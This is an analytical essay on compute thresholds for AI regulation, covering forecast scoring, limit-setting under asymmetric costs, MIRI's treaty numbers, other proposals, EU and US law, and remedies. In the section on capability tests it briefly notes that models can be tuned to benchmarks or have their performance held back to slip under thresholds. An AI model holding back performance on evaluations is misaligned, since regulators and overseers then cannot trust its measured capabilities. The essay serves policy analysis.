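A forecaster can learn how much to trust a range by checking earlier ranges against the outcomes. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% intervals, but forecasters can achieve that with very wide intervals. A standard remedy is the interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for any miss. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. Lower scores are better. For compute, it makes sense to measure both the width and the distance in factors of ten.

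Scher and his critic both forecast the least compute that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score by September 2026. Scher's interval spanned 2 orders of magnitude and his critic's spanned 1.2. If the answer had been 3 × 10^23 FLOP, both intervals would have contained it, and the critic would have scored 1.2 to Scher's 2, where lower is better. If it had been 2 × 10^22 FLOP, Scher would still have scored 2, but the critic's interval would have missed by 0.48 orders of magnitude and scored 6. One result would be little evidence of either forecaster's skill, and this question went unanswered because the index changed.

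Forecasts are more useful when someone can score them every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted how many models would exceed various amounts of training compute at the end of each year to 2028. To check their method, they ran it on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside its 90% intervals. This is limited evidence of accuracy because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, and four of the counts were zeros that it could hardly have missed. The forecasts from 2025 onward are a better test, but they all depend on the same growth assumptions, so they will tend to be right or wrong together.

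### When one error costs more than the other

If a limit on training compute is too high, someone can legally train a dangerous system, and if it is too low, it blocks or burdens harmless work. When the first error would do more harm, the regulator should set the limit below the median estimate of the compute needed to train a dangerous system.

Suppose the cost of either error grows with the number of factors of ten by which the limit is wrong. Each factor of ten costs a if the limit is too high and b if it is too low. Let q be the probability that the true requirement is below the limit. Lowering the limit slightly saves a with probability q and costs b with probability 1 − q, so the best limit is where aq = b(1 − q), or

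q = b / (a + b).

The next table applies the rule to a hypothetical capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. The limit has to hold for one year, and the rate follows Scher's distribution.

| Cost ratio a : b | Quantile of the requirement | Fall to plan for | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50th percentile | 20× | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4 : 1 | 20th percentile | 91× | 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 9 : 1 | 10th percentile | 200× | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
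| 99 : 1 | 1st percentile | 1,300× | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

The last row needs the most care because its limit depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve. Nobody has enough data to say what the fastest 1% of possible years would look like.

The rule also changes if a catastrophe is equally bad however far the limit was above the true danger threshold. The regulator should then keep lowering the limit until the next reduction would do more harm than the expected harm it prevents. If a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as lowering the limit by a factor of ten, the best limit in this example is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

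Caution sometimes means planning for slow progress rather than fast progress. For example, a company buying chips for a model it has promised by a certain date should assume slow progress, because being short of chips will probably cost it more than having some left over.

The best argument for a low limit is that governments can raise it if it proves too strict, but may be unable to contain a dangerous system once it exists. But a strict limit is certain to keep some medicines, software and research from being developed each year, while the catastrophe it guards against may be unlikely. It also affects people who pose no danger. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues list as an advantage of compute thresholds that they can spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, since only rich developers can afford the largest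 runs. This advantage shrinks as the threshold is lowered.

### MIRI's reasons for very low limits

MIRI's proposed treaty, which would halt work toward superintelligence, sets its thresholds at the cautious end. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, get approval and accept monitoring. They could keep using existing models, including larger ones, and governments could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. These provisions would reduce the harm from setting the limit too low.

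MIRI notes that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but it is hard to infer from this what dangerous capabilities it will have, and the laws hold only while methods and data stay the same. MIRI also thinks that current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, especially automated AI research. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

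In setting the upper limit at 10^24 FLOP, MIRI is betting that this won't be enough compute for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, which are the only ones monitors would allow in declared runs. Runs below the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP wouldn't be monitored, so MIRI is also betting that this amount won't be enough even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards. Illegal research would close the hundredfold gap between the limits in 4.2 years if it improved efficiency 3× a year, or in 1.5 years at 20×. A hidden project with many undeclared chips could ignore both limits.

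MIRI expected such a treaty to take effect one or two years after it wrote the proposal, and by then 10^24 FLOP would train a more capable model. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods MIRI had in mind, which is about the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. At 10× a year, the equivalent would be 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, close to the largest public runs of early 2025. MIRI wants to keep new models below the frontier as a precaution, but whether a 10^24 FLOP threshold does so depends on how fast efficiency improves and how soon governments sign.

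For the hypothetical capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, Scher's distribution gives a 4% chance that the requirement will be below 10^24 FLOP after one year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then be right for someone who thinks a limit that is too high is about 26 times as bad as one that is too low. If the requirement falls at the same unknown rate for two years, the chance rises to 47%, and that limit is no longer cautious because it is almost as likely to be too high as too low.

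MIRI set the lower limit at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users wouldn't exceed it by accident. It estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run would cost around $1 million, so a run at the lower limit would cost roughly $10,000. Many university groups and small companies can afford that, so they would need approval for fairly routine projects.

One commenter on MIRI's post objected that a plan shouldn't depend on rules nobody can enforce. If superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, no inspector could prevent it. (The 27 hours assume full 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation it would take about 70.) MIRI accepts that its limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored hardware probably isn't reliably enforceable, and it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose the numbers. Another commenter warned that politicians might dismiss limits so far below anything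 in current law.

### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals they reviewed name a limit. The four are MIRI's proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Maximum speed | Licence or monitoring above this speed |
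|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The highest and lowest compute limits in the bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Efficiency gains would make up that difference in 6.3 years at 3× a year or 2.3 years at 20× a year, so a treaty that started with the highest limit could eventually permit much more than its drafters intended.

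The speed limits also determine how long a run must take. At the *A Narrow Path* limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, a run needs 3.2 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a developer would reach the speed limit long before the limit on total compute. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run takes 116 days, which leaves much less time for anyone to intervene.

### Current law

Existing laws use compute to decide who has extra duties, and they don't ban large runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

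Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. They can then contest the presumption of systemic risk with benchmark results or other evidence, but the duties remain in force while the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

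The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 without changing this number. The amendments mainly delay rules for high-risk AI systems and leave the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Enforcement of the general-purpose rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* mentions a September briefing for EU countries about plans to change the threshold.

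American rules have mostly used 10^26 FLOP as their threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced that number, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the compute cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. A commenter on MIRI's post notes that the state's later law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. The commenter adds that an executive order from President Trump undermines SB 53, although a president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

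### How a fixed number ages

As budgets grow, more models cross a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning estimated how many will do so by projecting the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1× a year. They assigned 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, then divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as past years. The table gives their median counts with 90% intervals.

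| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar result using a different method. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030, the median is 235 models, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The scenarios differ mainly in spending, with the most expensive computing cluster costing $30 billion in the conservative scenario and about $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

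The two forecasts agree partly because both use Epoch's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them qualified as notable. Neither forecast is an exact count of the models that EU law covers, because some models are available only outside the EU and a company that modifies an existing model may have duties of its own.

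At the same time, efficiency gains allow increasingly capable models to fall below the threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. Training a model that needed that much compute then would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later if efficiency improved 3× a year, or 10^22 FLOP if it improved 10× a year. The threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional and misses smaller ones that would once have been at the frontier.

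These two effects call for opposite corrections, so no single threshold can correct for both. To keep covering the same capability, the regulator has to divide the threshold by f each year, but to keep covering the same number of leading developers, it has to raise the threshold about as fast as the largest runs grow, roughly 5× a year. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold after two years would be 1.1 × 10^24 under the first approach, if f is 3, and 2.5 × 10^26 under the second.

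Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why both jobs matter. Efficiency gains have an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every developer get more from the same compute. If methods become ten times as efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^25, while one with 10^26 can do what would have taken 10^27. The large developer stays ahead and tends to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

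A threshold near the frontier can therefore give governments warning before a capability spreads. If a follower has a twentieth of the leader's compute and efficiency improves 3× a year, the follower reaches the same capability 2.7 years later. If efficiency improves 20× a year, the warning shrinks to one year. After that, governments need defences against the capability or some way to limit who gets it, because a frontier threshold won't cover the followers.

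### Remedies

**Regular revision** is the simplest remedy, but the regulator has to decide what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since the EU can examine only a limited number properly. They would raise it to 10^26 FLOP. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, even that would cover 24 models by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027, so it would soon need raising again. Better forecasts could help the regulator time these revisions. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission is considering industry-wide forecasts that include algorithmic efficiency. It also describes a proposal for developers to estimate when their future systems will exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached.

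**A threshold relative to the frontier** rises automatically as the largest training run grows. It could cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028, with 90% intervals that together run from 6 to 35. Actual counts may vary more than the median does. Between 2020 and 2023, the yearly count ranged from 7 to 19.

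This design has practical problems too. A developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, because that depends on runs its competitors keep secret. One very large run could also release many other developers from their duties. If the largest run jumps from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 no longer qualifies, though it is no less dangerous. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute level of compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

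**Capability tests** avoid the need to forecast efficiency. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from several benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. The scores are weighted using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination that best captures the differences between models. The regulator would pick a reference model and give extra duties to any model that scores above it, including small, efficient ones. But developers can tune their models to the tests or hold back performance, and the regulator has to replace benchmarks once most models do well on them.

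Tests also come too late for some purposes, because a regulator can run them only on a trained model, whereas it can estimate a run's compute before the run starts. This is the main reason MIRI prefers compute limits, even though it would ideally restrict capabilities directly. The EU gets some of the benefit of both by using compute to trigger the first check and letting evidence about capabilities change the result. Pistillo and colleagues likewise recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter, with a procedure for updating it.

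Limits on hardware are easier to check in advance because chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. This would work equally well at any FLOP limit, but inspectors would still have to find the chips people already own. Training methods that work over slow connections could also let developers combine many small sites or use consumer graphics cards, which the proposed tracking doesn't cover.

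A speed limit also delays training less as methods improve. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP takes 3.2 years to train. Once methods are 100 times as efficient, it takes 12 days, and the regulator would have to lower the limit 100-fold to restore the original delay.
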